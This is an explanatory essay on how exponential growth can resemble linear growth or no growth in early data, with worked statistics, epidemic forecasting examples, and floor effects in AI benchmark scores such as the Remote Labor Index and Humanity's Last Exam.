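# Why exponential progress can look linear or absent at first, and how slow components affect total growth

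## The argument and the kinds of growth it compares

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in each period. Money at compound interest grows this way, and so does an epidemic in its first weeks, while each infected person passes the disease to roughly the same number of others. Early on, exponential growth is hard to tell from growth by a fixed amount, and a quantity that starts small enough may not seem to grow at all. Technology forecasters have therefore argued that modest results from a young technology are weak evidence that later results will be modest too. This argument usually comes with a second claim, that a process can speed up greatly overall even if some of its parts are slow. Both claims are now used in disputes about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance. Each holds in some cases and fails in others, and the arithmetic of growth explains much of the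 difference.

### Four growth laws

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. A quantity that starts at *a* and gains *b* per period is *x* = *a* + *bt* after *t* periods. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in each period, so *x* = *a*(1 + *g*)^*t*, where *g* is the growth rate per period (0.10 for 10 percent). The time the quantity takes to double is therefore constant. It is *T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), or 7.3 periods at 10 percent growth. Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* estimates the doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate, which is close enough for most purposes, and notes that ten doublings make a quantity about a thousand times larger.

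In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. One form is hyperbolic growth, *x* = *a*/(1 − *t*/*t*\*), which reaches infinity at the finite date *t*\*. If *t*\* is 11, the first doubling takes 5.5 periods, the second takes 2.75, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 11 periods. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic trend must break before *t*\*.

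The logistic curve, also called an S-curve or sigmoid, has a ceiling *K*: *x* = *K*/(1 + ((*K* − *a*)/*a*)*e*^(−*rt*)), where *a* is the starting value and *r* sets the early growth rate. Its percentage growth rate is proportional to the distance left to the ceiling. The curve is nearly exponential far below *K*, is steepest at its inflection point halfway to *K*, and then levels off.

Here all four laws start at 100 and reach 110 after one period.

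| Period | Linear (+10) | Exponential (+10%) | Hyperbolic (infinite at period 11) | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 122 | 121 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 183 | 159 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 1,100 | 244 |
| 20 | 300 | 673 | – | 483 |
| 40 | 500 | 4,526 | – | 887 |

After two periods the four values lie within 2 percent of one another, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. By period 40 the exponential quantity is nine times the linear one and five times the logistic one. An exponential quantity can also trail a linear one for a while. An example in the review Inference compares two series that start at one, one adding ten at each step and the other doubling. The adding series is ahead after five steps, 51 to 32, but the doubling series leads after ten, 1,024 to 101.

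Analysts usually tell these laws apart by plotting the data on a log scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter. Linear growth appears as a curve that keeps getting less steep, superexponential growth curves upward, and logistic growth is straight at first and then flattens.

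All this assumes a measure on which "twice as much" means something. As *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on charting AI progress, points out, two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one, because the Celsius scale has no true zero. Many AI test scores have the same defect. One measure that avoids it is the time horizon, the length of task at which a statistical fit predicts that an AI system will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. The research group METR tracks the time horizon on software tasks and estimates that it doubles about every seven months, according to *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025).

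### The two premises

The argument rests on these two statements:

1. Early data often cannot tell exponential growth from linear growth, so modest results so far do not show that later results will be modest.
2. Finding a slow or linear part in a system does not settle how fast the whole will grow.

Each premise blocks an inference that a sceptic might draw, but neither establishes that anything is growing exponentially. Concluding that AI will soon transform the economy requires further evidence that the growth is exponential and that it will last. The first premise also doesn't favour either side, since a data series too short to rule out exponential growth is also too short to rule out linear growth. Exponential and superexponential growth can also be hard to tell apart. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's figures, found that they fit both equally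 well.

The strength of the second premise depends on how the parts combine. If they add up, the fastest-growing part eventually dominates the total, but if each part needs all the others, as in a chain of production steps, the total grows only as fast as the slowest part.

### Kurzweil and the human genome

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) contrasted an "intuitive linear" view of technological progress with a "historical exponential" one. He argued that even sophisticated observers project today's pace forward, because people judge the pace of change by their recent experience and any short stretch of an exponential curve is close to a straight line. He gave the internet as an example. In the 1980s it quadrupled from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years without the public noticing. A decade later it quadrupled from 20 million to 80 million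 nodes, again in two years, and the public did notice.

Kurzweil also used the contrast to make forecasts. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years of work at the current rate. But he said the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the work would take only 25 calendar years. That figure assumes the rate doubles all at once at the start of each decade. If it doubles smoothly, the work takes about 30 years. A larger problem is that "rate of progress" has no agreed unit, so nobody can check whether it doubles.

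The essay also contains a version of the second premise. Kurzweil granted that each particular technology follows an S-curve, and expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. He thought computing as a whole would keep growing because a new technology takes over when the old one nears its limit, as had already happened at least four times in the twentieth century. This is a fair reading of the history of computing, but it is much weaker as a law for all technology, because the mathematics of S-curves doesn't guarantee that a successor will arrive in time.

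Kurzweil's most repeated example is the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, of human DNA. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that critics expected the job to take thousands of years at the initial scanning speed, but that the fifteen-year project finished slightly early. In fact, the project had only a working draft in January 2001. The finished sequence came in April 2003 and covered about 99 percent of the regions that contain genes, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, NHGRI (2003). In later tellings, Kurzweil added that the project had sequenced about 1 percent of the genome halfway through, and that sceptics took this for failure. But seven doublings multiply a quantity by 128, so 1 percent is less than seven doublings from 100 percent, and at one doubling a year the project was on time.

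The sequencing record fits the arithmetic fairly well. The project formally began in 1990, according to a review by JASON (1997), a group of scientists who advise the US government. *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?*, an independent running tally by Strategic Genomics, gives the original target as 2005, which puts the midpoint in 1997 or early 1998. In February 1998 public databases held 84 million finished bases, a little under 3 percent of the 3.1 billion that researchers then expected, so Kurzweil's figure is somewhat low for that date but of the right order of magnitude. The count reached 180 million by October 1998. The tally's notes, *Human genome methods*, give 571 million for March 2000, and *Meeting Highlights* (Wixon, 2001) reported 1.75 billion for October 2001. From February 1998 to October 2001, the finished sequence doubled about every ten months. Growth then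 had to slow, because less than half of the expected sequence remained. The final count was 2.86 billion bases, or 92 percent of the original estimate, because the genome was a little smaller than expected and the project left out some complex regions.

The example is misleading about causes. The project's stated goal was to map the chromosomes first and complete the sequence last. NHGRI's *Pilot Study Explores Feasibility of Sequencing Human DNA* (1996) announced the first trial of large-scale human sequencing only in April 1996, with a first-year budget of just over $18 million. The tiny share sequenced by 1997 was therefore close to what the plan implied, and it is weak evidence of whether a steady exponential had been running unnoticed since 1990.

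The later growth also took a deliberate effort. Francis Collins, who managed the project, described the decision behind it in *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (2001). In February 1999, with less than 15 percent of the genome sequenced even counting rough drafts, the heads of the main centres met in Houston and spent most of a day arguing over whether to bring the deadline for a draft forward by 18 months. Some centres would have to expand tenfold within months, though past expansions of more than two- or threefold in a year had almost never worked. They agreed anyway, with a large increase in funding on the way, and the share in at least draft form rose from 10 to 90 percent in 15 months, according to *The Human Genome Sequence Expedition*. Accounts differ on why this happened when it did. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* credits competition from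 Celera, a private company that had set out to sequence the genome first. Collins acknowledged that the rivalry added an incentive but attributed most of the advances to the project's own earlier work.

The genome project supports the first premise, because the low share sequenced by the midpoint was a poor guide to the outcome. It gives much less support to the idea that exponential growth, once under way, continues on its own. The project had a fixed target and a method that worked, and its backers paid for the expansion when it was needed. People also retell this example because the project succeeded.

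### The comparison with Covid-19

The current form of the argument compares AI progress to the spread of the coronavirus in early 2020. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who earlier worked on the game-playing program AlphaGo at DeepMind, made the comparison in a September 2025 post titled "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". According to the trade outlet PPC Land, he recalled that politicians and journalists kept treating a pandemic as "a remote possibility or a localized phenomenon" long after its scale was obvious from the trend. He thought people were making the same mistake about AI when they compared conversations with one model and the next, found little difference, and concluded that progress had stopped.

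Schrittwieser's evidence was METR's time horizon and GDPval, an OpenAI test in which graders compare the work of models and professionals on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations without knowing which is which. Extending the trends, he expected models to work alone for an eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, and at least one model to match human experts across many industries by the end of that year. Because these forecasts have dates, they are easier to check than Kurzweil's centuries of progress.

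The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar case in *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, crediting the Covid comparison to the philosopher Will MacAskill. In the pandemic's first weeks, news reports cautioned against alarm because the virus had infected only some 300 people outside China. People who looked at the doubling time instead of the count expected it to spread widely. The essay attributes the general mistake to a human habit of assuming that trends are linear, which researchers have tested with Covid-19 case numbers.

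Some of the essay's projections are very sensitive to the doubling time. The essay says that if the length of task AI can manage doubles twice a year, it will grow a millionfold in a decade. That is correct, but at the seven-month doubling time the essay cites elsewhere, the growth would be about 145,000-fold. The essay also says that progress would remain explosive if the main trends slowed by a factor of five, but this depends heavily on the trend. It estimates that the number of AI models the world can run grows 25-fold a year. If that growth took five years instead of one, the number would still grow more than 600-fold in ten years. Task length would grow about elevenfold over the same period if its doubling time rose from seven months to 35.

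An epidemic has a known mechanism, since each case produces new cases at a rate that doctors can estimate, and a count of infections has a true zero. AI progress has looser feedback and no settled unit of measurement. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* concedes that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for Covid and that progress may plateau. It argues only that the limits of present AI don't justify confidence that AI will stay limited. This follows from the first premise, provided there is independent evidence, such as a straight line on a log scale, that the growth is exponential.

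### Three objections

Exponential trends end, as Covid-19's exponential spread did, and early data seldom show where growth will level off. Bottlenecks limit total output however much the other parts of a process improve, and they can hold a whole system close to the speed of its slowest step. People can also explain away any flat data by saying "it is still early". Kurzweil writes that a young exponential trend is "so flat that it looks like no trend at all", but that description fits just as well for a technology that is not improving.

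## How long exponential growth can pass for a straight line

A quantity that grows exponentially can appear to grow in a straight line until it has doubled enough times while being measured for the curve to stand out from the noise in the measurements. Calendar time matters only because it determines the number of doublings.

### The straight line inside the exponential

It helps to write exponential growth as *x* = *ae*^(*rt*), where *r* is the continuous growth rate, equal to ln(1 + *g*). The doubling time is then ln 2 / *r*. The exponential function is the sum of an endless series:

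*e*^(*rt*) = 1 + *rt* + (*rt*)²/2 + (*rt*)³/6 + …

The first two terms of the exponential series, 1 + *rt*, form a straight line, and the remaining terms add the curvature. After a tenth of a doubling, *rt* is 0.069, and the squared term adds 0.0024, about 3.5 percent of what the linear term adds. After one full doubling, the linear term accounts for 69 percent of the growth so far. After three doublings, the quantity is eight times its starting value, while the straight line gives only 3.1 times.

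That line touches the curve at the start of the data, but an analyst would fit a line to all the data, which makes the curvature harder to see. Over one doubling, a straight line joining the two end points is only 6 percent above the exponential at the midpoint. Over two doublings the gap is 25 percent, and over three it is 59 percent.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst takes ten evenly spaced measurements of an exponentially growing quantity. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation equal to 10 percent of the quantity's value at the middle of the measurement period. The analyst fits a parabola and checks whether the coefficient of its squared term differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

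Let *s* be the time from the middle of the window and *m* the level there. To second order, the true curve is *m*(1 + *rs* + *r*²*s*²/2), so the coefficient on *s*² is *mr*²/2. If the measurements are a time *d* apart, they lie at −4.5*d*, −3.5*d* and so on up to 4.5*d*. In units of *d*², the squares of these distances are 20.25, 12.25, 6.25, 2.25 and 0.25, each occurring twice, with a mean of 8.25. Their squared deviations from that mean add up to 2 × (12² + 4² + 2² + 6² + 8²) = 528, whose square root is 23.0. A least-squares fit therefore estimates the coefficient with a standard error of 0.1*m* / (23.0*d*²). Dividing the true coefficient by this error gives

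*z* = (*mr*²/2) × 23.0*d*² / (0.1*m*) = 115(*rd*)².

If the data span *n* doublings, the nine gaps between measurements give 9*rd* = *n* ln 2, so *rd* = 0.077*n* and *z* = 0.68*n*². The curvature is about 0.7 standard errors after one doubling, 2.7 after two and 6 after three. Including the higher terms of the series raises the last two figures only slightly, to 2.8 and 6.7.

Analysts commonly require an estimate to be at least two standard errors from zero before they call an effect real. By that standard, an analyst would detect the curvature about one time in ten after one doubling, about four times in five after two, and almost always after three. After one doubling, the fitted curve would bend downward instead of upward about one time in four.

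The same calculation works for other numbers of measurements and other amounts of noise.

| Measurements | Noise (% of mid-window level) | *z* after 1 doubling | *z* after 2 | *z* after 3 | Doublings needed for *z* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 7.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 12.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
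| 5 | 20 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Waiting for another doubling helps far more than measuring more often, because *z* grows with the square of the number of doublings. Even five measurements with 20 percent noise will usually show the curvature after three doublings. These figures assume independent errors. Errors often carry over from one measurement to the next, which can create false curvature or hide real curvature, and the analyst then needs more data.

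The calendar time before the curve becomes visible depends on the growth rate. A virus whose cases double every three days completes 1.7 doublings in about five days, but an economy growing by 2 percent a year takes 60 years. The early internet in Kurzweil's example had doubled twice, so ten reasonably careful counts would probably have shown the curve. The public therefore missed it because the network was small, not because its growth looked linear.

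### Why an exponential has no knee

The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) says that exponential curves have no "knee", the point where slow growth is supposed to turn into fast growth. People often say that a technology has reached its knee or is about to, and the post quotes Kurzweil as saying that growth beyond the knee "turns explosive and profoundly transformative".

The objection is correct. Moving along an exponential by a time *s* multiplies every value by the same factor, since *ae*^(*r*(*t* + *s*)) = *e*^(*rs*) × *ae*^(*rt*). If the vertical axis is rescaled by that factor, the new stretch of curve looks exactly like the old one. For example, on a chart from 2000 to 2020, a quantity that doubles every year reaches an eighth of the chart's height in 2017 and looks nearly flat before then. If the chart stops in 2010 instead, the quantity reaches an eighth of the height in 2007,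 a year that looked flat on the first chart. The apparent bend always lies a few doublings before the right-hand edge. The moment when an exponential seems to shoot upward is therefore always "just about now", according to the blog The Technium.

An exponential curve has a point of sharpest curvature, where the slope is 0.71. But slope depends on the units, so switching from years to months, or from dollars to thousands of dollars, moves that point to another date. On a log scale the bend disappears. *J-Curve for human population growth*, a teaching page from Portland State University, warns against reading a hockey-stick chart as proof that the growth rate has recently risen. The chart has that shape even when the growth rate has never changed.

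A growing quantity can still cross a threshold that matters. For example, an epidemic overwhelms a hospital when patients outnumber beds. When that happens depends on the number of beds, and the curve doesn't change shape on that day. Anyone who says AI is at the knee of a curve therefore needs to say which threshold they mean.

### Growth between linear and exponential

Many real processes grow faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. Epidemiologists have a simple model that covers the whole range. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2016), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase*, took an equation already in use in demography and fitted it to 20 outbreaks:

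*dC*/*dt* = *rC*^*p*

Here *C* is the cumulative number of cases, *r* is a growth rate and *p* is a number between 0 and 1. If *p* is 0, new cases arrive at a constant rate and the total grows linearly. If *p* is 1, new cases are proportional to the total and growth is exponential. In between, *C*^(1 − *p*) grows linearly, which gives

*C*(*t*) = [*C*(0)^(1 − *p*) + *r*(1 − *p*)*t*]^(1/(1 − *p*)).

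The total then grows like a power of time, quadratically when *p* is 1/2 and cubically when *p* is 2/3. Its doubling time lengthens roughly in proportion to the time elapsed. This pattern is plausible for a disease like Ebola, which spreads through close contact. An infected person's contacts often know one another, so there are soon few new people nearby to infect.

Viboud and colleagues estimated *p* from the rising part of each outbreak. Five of their results show how much the precision varied.

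| Outbreak | Data points | Estimate of *p* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, San Francisco, 1918 | 19 days | 0.98 | 0.91–1.0 |
| Smallpox, Khulna (Bangladesh), 1972 | 9 weeks | 0.95 | 0.85–1.0 |
| Ebola, Guéckédou (Guinea), 2014 | 11 weeks | 0.71 | 0.31–1.0 |
| Ebola, Montserrado (Liberia), 2014 | 10 weeks | 0.60 | 0.46–0.77 |
| Ebola, Bomi (Liberia), 2014 | 8 weeks | 0.14 | 0–0.37 |

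In Guéckédou, the district where the West African Ebola epidemic is thought to have begun, eleven weeks of case counts fitted anything from slightly faster than linear growth to fully exponential growth. But nineteen days of data ruled out linear growth in San Francisco, and eight weeks ruled out exponential growth in Bomi. Across all the outbreaks the average *p* was 0.61, so exponential growth was far from universal even at the start. The outbreaks were a convenience sample, though, and the estimates do not identify causes. A low *p* may reflect how people mix, or it may mean they had already begun to avoid one another.

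Small differences in *p* have large effects later. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, simulated outbreaks with *p* just below 1 and fitted an exponential to the first 15 days, or three generations of infection. The forecasts went wrong within the next three generations. For example, with one initial case, *r* = 0.4 per day and *p* = 0.96, their equation gives about 217 cases after 15 days. An exponential drawn through the first case and that total reaches 47,000 by day 30, while the equation's total is only 18,000. Chowell and Viboud add that scarce early data may not show which kind of growth is under way.

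### How late a ceiling shows itself

At the other end of the curve, exponential growth is hard to tell from logistic growth, which eventually levels off. Every logistic curve approaches a matching exponential as you go back in time. If *x* is the logistic curve, *K* its ceiling and *E* the matching exponential, then *x*/*E* = 1 − *x*/*K*. The logistic curve is therefore below the exponential by the same percentage as the share of the ceiling it has reached. The gap is only 1 percent of the exponential's value when the logistic curve is at 1 percent of its ceiling, and it grows to 50 percent at the inflection point.

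In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, a critique of Kurzweil, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) tabulated this gap between the exponential and logistic curves. He gives 11.1 percent where the formula gives 10 because he divides by the logistic value instead of the exponential one. He judged that nobody could confuse the two curves once the gap by his measure reached 15 percent, which happens when the logistic curve is at 13 percent of its ceiling.

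That is too optimistic, because an analyst has to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and fitting a slightly slower exponential removes most of the gap between the exponential and the logistic curve. Suppose ten measurements, each with 10 percent noise, follow a logistic curve from 1 percent of its ceiling to 10 percent. The quantity has grown tenfold, so the analyst can easily rule out linear growth. But on a log scale, the downward bend that reveals the ceiling is only about 0.3 standard errors. If the ten measurements instead run from 1 percent to 40 percent of the ceiling, the bend reaches two standard errors, but by then less than one and a half doublings remain before the ceiling.

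This example assumes a logistic curve, which makes the analyst's task easier. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow. Below that level, even unlimited, perfect measurements contain no information about the ceiling. The paper also simulates two contagions with quite different levels of immunity and incubation periods. Their case counts are the same for 18 days and then diverge sharply.

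Sandberg and colleagues found that S-curves fitted to early data tend to be wrong in a particular way, usually placing the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They give the long run of failed "peak oil" forecasts as an example. Another is a July 2020 paper that used a logistic model to predict a worldwide total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

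Modis's own forecasts had a similar problem. He argued that growth processes begin to affect society seriously at 7 to 13 percent of their ceiling, so at most a 14-fold increase remains after that. But in his main examples, he calculated these percentages from ceilings he had fitted or assumed. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent of the population within ten years, though he said it would rise again later. By 2020, more than half of the world's population was online.

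### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemics are a good test of whether early data can reveal a turning point, because researchers understand the mechanism well and have daily counts. In the standard model, susceptible people catch the disease at a rate β and infected people recover at a rate γ. Early growth depends only on the difference, β − γ. Many pairs of values therefore produce nearly the same early curve but lead to different outcomes.

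In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) showed how badly noisy data can skew estimates of an epidemic's spread. They simulated an epidemic roughly like New York City's in early 2020, added noise to the daily infections 1,000 times, and estimated the infection rate β and recovery rate γ each time. The true reproduction number β/γ, the average number of people one case infects at the start, was 3. The estimates ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data ran until over half the population had been infected. In this model, about 76 percent of people eventually catch the disease at the low estimate and 99 percent at the high one.

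Some features of an outbreak are easier to estimate than others. In simulations from *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023), five days of data made the true growth rate more than 25 times as probable as it had been beforehand. The final size of the outbreak remained poorly known for much longer. The timing and height of the peak were harder to estimate than the growth rate but easier than the final size, and were fairly well identified by the time the peak arrived.

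The best-known study of the problem concerns Spain's first wave of Covid-19. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone can forecast an epidemic's turning point precisely while it is still spreading, and answered that no one can. They extended the standard model so that susceptible people enter confinement at a rate *q* and leave it at a rate *p* (unrelated to the *p* of the growth model above). After a lockdown begins, infections shift from their original exponential rate to a new one,

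β*p*/(*p* + *q*) − λ,

where λ is the combined rate of recovery and death. If this number is negative, cases peak and fall. If it is positive, they keep growing exponentially, only more slowly. In both cases the curve bends downward after the lockdown, so the bend does not show that the epidemic is under control.

With one set of values from the fit (β = 0.425, *p* = 0.007, *q* = 0.062 and λ = 0.021 per day), the doubling time lengthens from under two days to about a month, but growth never stops. If *p*, the fraction of confined people who leave confinement each day, were 0.003 instead, infections would eventually decline. Early case counts aren't precise enough to distinguish these two values of *p*.

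Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. It fit past cases well, but plausible futures ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. The model gave only a 26 percent probability that the measures then in force would produce a peak at all. Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. The stricter measures may have made the difference, so the peak doesn't refute the forecast. After the peak, the date when active cases would fall below 1,000 was still uncertain by about three months.

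Even with perfect, noise-free data generated from their own model, Castro and colleagues found that the growing phase allowed a wide spread of futures. The data were still informative, because the fit gave confinement only a 3 percent chance of stopping the simulated epidemic, and in the simulation confinement did fail.

Other outbreaks also suggest that a turning point becomes clear at about the time it happens. In the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, the method in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* could detect three turning points five to ten days after each occurred. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size stabilized once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Some forecasts have correctly predicted a turning point, but only shortly before it happened. *Mathematical appraisal of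 SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports a forecast completed on 10 April 2022 that correctly placed the turning point on 13 April.

### Why the difficulty is symmetrical

Early data alone favour neither a takeoff nor a plateau. Over a single doubling, the data cannot distinguish linear from exponential growth. Several doublings are usually enough to rule out a straight line, but the same data may fit a ceiling ten times the current level as well as one a thousand times higher.

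The choice of formula determines whether a fitted curve predicts endless growth or a plateau, because a logistic formula has a ceiling and an exponential one doesn't. Forecasters on either side can mistake that assumption for a finding. In the online discussion *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, one contributor observes that most attempts to forecast when an exponential will bend are far off. Another replies that a model should still include the bend, because it will come. Both are right, but their points don't establish when the bend will happen.

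To estimate a ceiling early, a forecaster needs information from outside the data series. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, so a population count gives an upper limit before the first case appears. Nobody has a comparable figure for the length of task that AI can complete, which is one reason curves that fit the past data equally well can lead to very different forecasts.

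## Why real progress can register as no progress

The curve fitting so far assumed that an analyst can measure the growing quantity directly, with some noise. Most tests of AI systems instead produce a bounded score, usually the percentage of items a system gets right, which can't go below 0 or above 100. Near those limits, a system can change a lot while its score barely moves. Test designers call this a floor effect near 0 and a ceiling effect near 100. For example, a pupil who learns fractions in the autumn and algebra in the spring will probably get zero on a calculus exam after each term.

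### A year on the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including floor plans, animations and data analyses. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. Work that falls short gets no credit. In October 2025 the best agent tested, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects, or six. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3 percent, or 99, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026).

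Converting the scores to log-odds shows any progress that the floor may have hidden before 2025. If *p* is the pass rate, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which equal zero at 50 percent and have no lower or upper limit. When *p* is small, a tenfold rise adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, whether it runs from 0.01 to 0.1 percent or from 0.1 to 1 percent.

The 2025 score is ln(0.025/0.975) = −3.66, and the 2026 score is ln(0.413/0.587) = −0.35, a gain of 3.31 in just over a year. If the score had risen at the same pace the year before, it would have started at −6.98, which is a pass rate of about 0.1 percent. The expected number of passes among 240 projects would then have been 0.2, and the index would have recorded zero about four times in five.

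| Date | Log-odds | Pass rate | Expected passes out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 (extrapolated) | −10.29 | 0.003% | 0.01 |
| Autumn 2024 (extrapolated) | −6.98 | 0.09% | 0.2 |
| October 2025 (measured) | −3.66 | 2.5% | 6 |
| November 2026 (measured) | −0.35 | 41.3% | 99 |
| End of 2027 (extrapolated) | 2.96 | 95% | 228 |

The log-odds rise by the same amount from each row to the next. Between 2023 and 2024 the pass rate would have risen 27-fold, but the index would most likely have shown zero in both years. The last row illustrates the ceiling and is not a forecast. Another gain of the same size after it would add less than five points.

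Seven months before the index came out, Erdil (2025) predicted in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that AI systems would do very poorly on any good benchmark of remote work. He warned that a straight line through such scores might put success decades or even centuries away. He was right about the straight line. If an analyst had taken the 2024 score as zero and assumed a gain of 2.5 points a year, the line would have reached 41.3 percent in 2041.

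### What the two scores leave open

A straight line fits any two points on any scale, so these two can't show that the log-odds rose steadily. On the probit scale, a common alternative based on the normal curve, a straight line gives a 2024 pass rate of about 0.01 percent. If the pass rate itself grew exponentially, it was 0.15 percent in 2024. All of these estimates make a recorded zero likely, but they differ more than tenfold.

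The 2.5 percent pass rate is also imprecise because it rests on only six passes. If the 240 projects are a random sample of freelance work, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 5.4 percent. Working back in log-odds from those limits gives a 2024 pass rate anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5 percent.

The scores also come from different agents, and the test conditions changed during the year. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents in the newer tests had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise drafts, with a budget of $150 per project for Claude Fable 5. Such conditions can matter a lot when scores are near zero. In the original tests, GPT-5 passed four projects using a command line but only two using a graphical desktop. Better tools and larger budgets may therefore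 account for some of the year's gain, and comparing only the first and last scores can't separate their effect from improvement in the models.

The first and last scores also don't show how uneven the rise between them was. After the index came out, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 2.5 percent. A newer version of Manus set a record of 2.9 percent, but it passed only one more project than the original Manus. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 4.2 percent, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent around the middle of 2026. Its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9 percent in September, when a steady rise in log-odds would have given about 29 percent. More than half of the year's gain in percentage points came in the last two months.

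### Progress below the pass mark

A finer measure can detect improvement among agents that nearly always fail. Mazeika and colleagues also had judges compare two agents' attempts at the same project and choose the one closer to acceptance. They converted these choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. With professionals fixed at 1,000, Manus rated 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 411, which implies odds of about 1.8 to 1 in favour of Manus. The difference in their pass counts, six against two, could easily be due to luck.

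Judges agreed less often on the finer measure. They agreed 94 percent of the time on whether a piece of work passed, but only 57 percent of the time on how two agents' attempts compared. Chance alone would give 33 percent agreement on the comparison.

An agent can improve without passing more projects because a submission can fail for several reasons at once. Judges found corrupted files in about 18 percent of the agents' submissions, incomplete work in 36 percent and poor quality in 46 percent, and many submissions had several of these faults. An agent that stops corrupting its files still fails if the work inside is poor. On a project to redesign an engagement ring, the Center for AI Safety found Fable 5's version much better than those of earlier models, but still not good enough for a paying client.

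The research group Epoch AI got similarly contrasting results when it tested models on its own staff's work. In a small trial by one of its researchers, models failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in a later, larger trial, the leading models scored 65 percent on a rubric that gives partial credit. The next month, with newer models available, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Managers need the pass-or-fail result to decide whether to hand over a job, but partial-credit scores are more useful to forecasters.

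A measure at its floor reads the same whether or not there is progress, so anyone who claims progress below the floor needs a second measure that shows it, such as the Elo ratings.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of about 2,500 expert-level academic questions, also rose quickly from a low start. The best model scored 8 percent in the paper that introduced the test in early 2025. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent using tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In log-odds, the score rose from −2.44 to 1.06 in a little under two years. Going back by the same amount from 8 percent gives 0.3 percent, or about seven correct answers on this test. A model with that success rate might well get no answers right on a test with 240 questions.

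The low starting point was partly deliberate. The exam's makers tried each question on the leading models of the time and rejected any that the models could answer. Scores on a test built this way start near the minimum, however capable the models are at other tasks, and some of the first gains may come from lucky guesses.

Test conditions also affect scores. R&D World (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 41.4 percent without tools and 52.2 percent with them, so part of the rise from 8 percent comes from adding tools. Refusals can lower a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 declined to answer 9 percent of the questions and still set a record of 53 percent. If a company relaxes its safeguards, its model's score can rise without any gain in the model's knowledge.

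As test scores approach 100 percent, progress becomes harder to see. A model that goes from 98 to 99 percent has halved its errors but gained only one point. If the answer key contains mistakes, even a perfect model will fall short of 100.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about floor effects in language models, under the name "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One example was arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 got almost none of the problems right until the model reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and then accuracy rose sharply. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the smaller models' scores, which was worrying for safety because a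 dangerous ability might appear with equally little warning.

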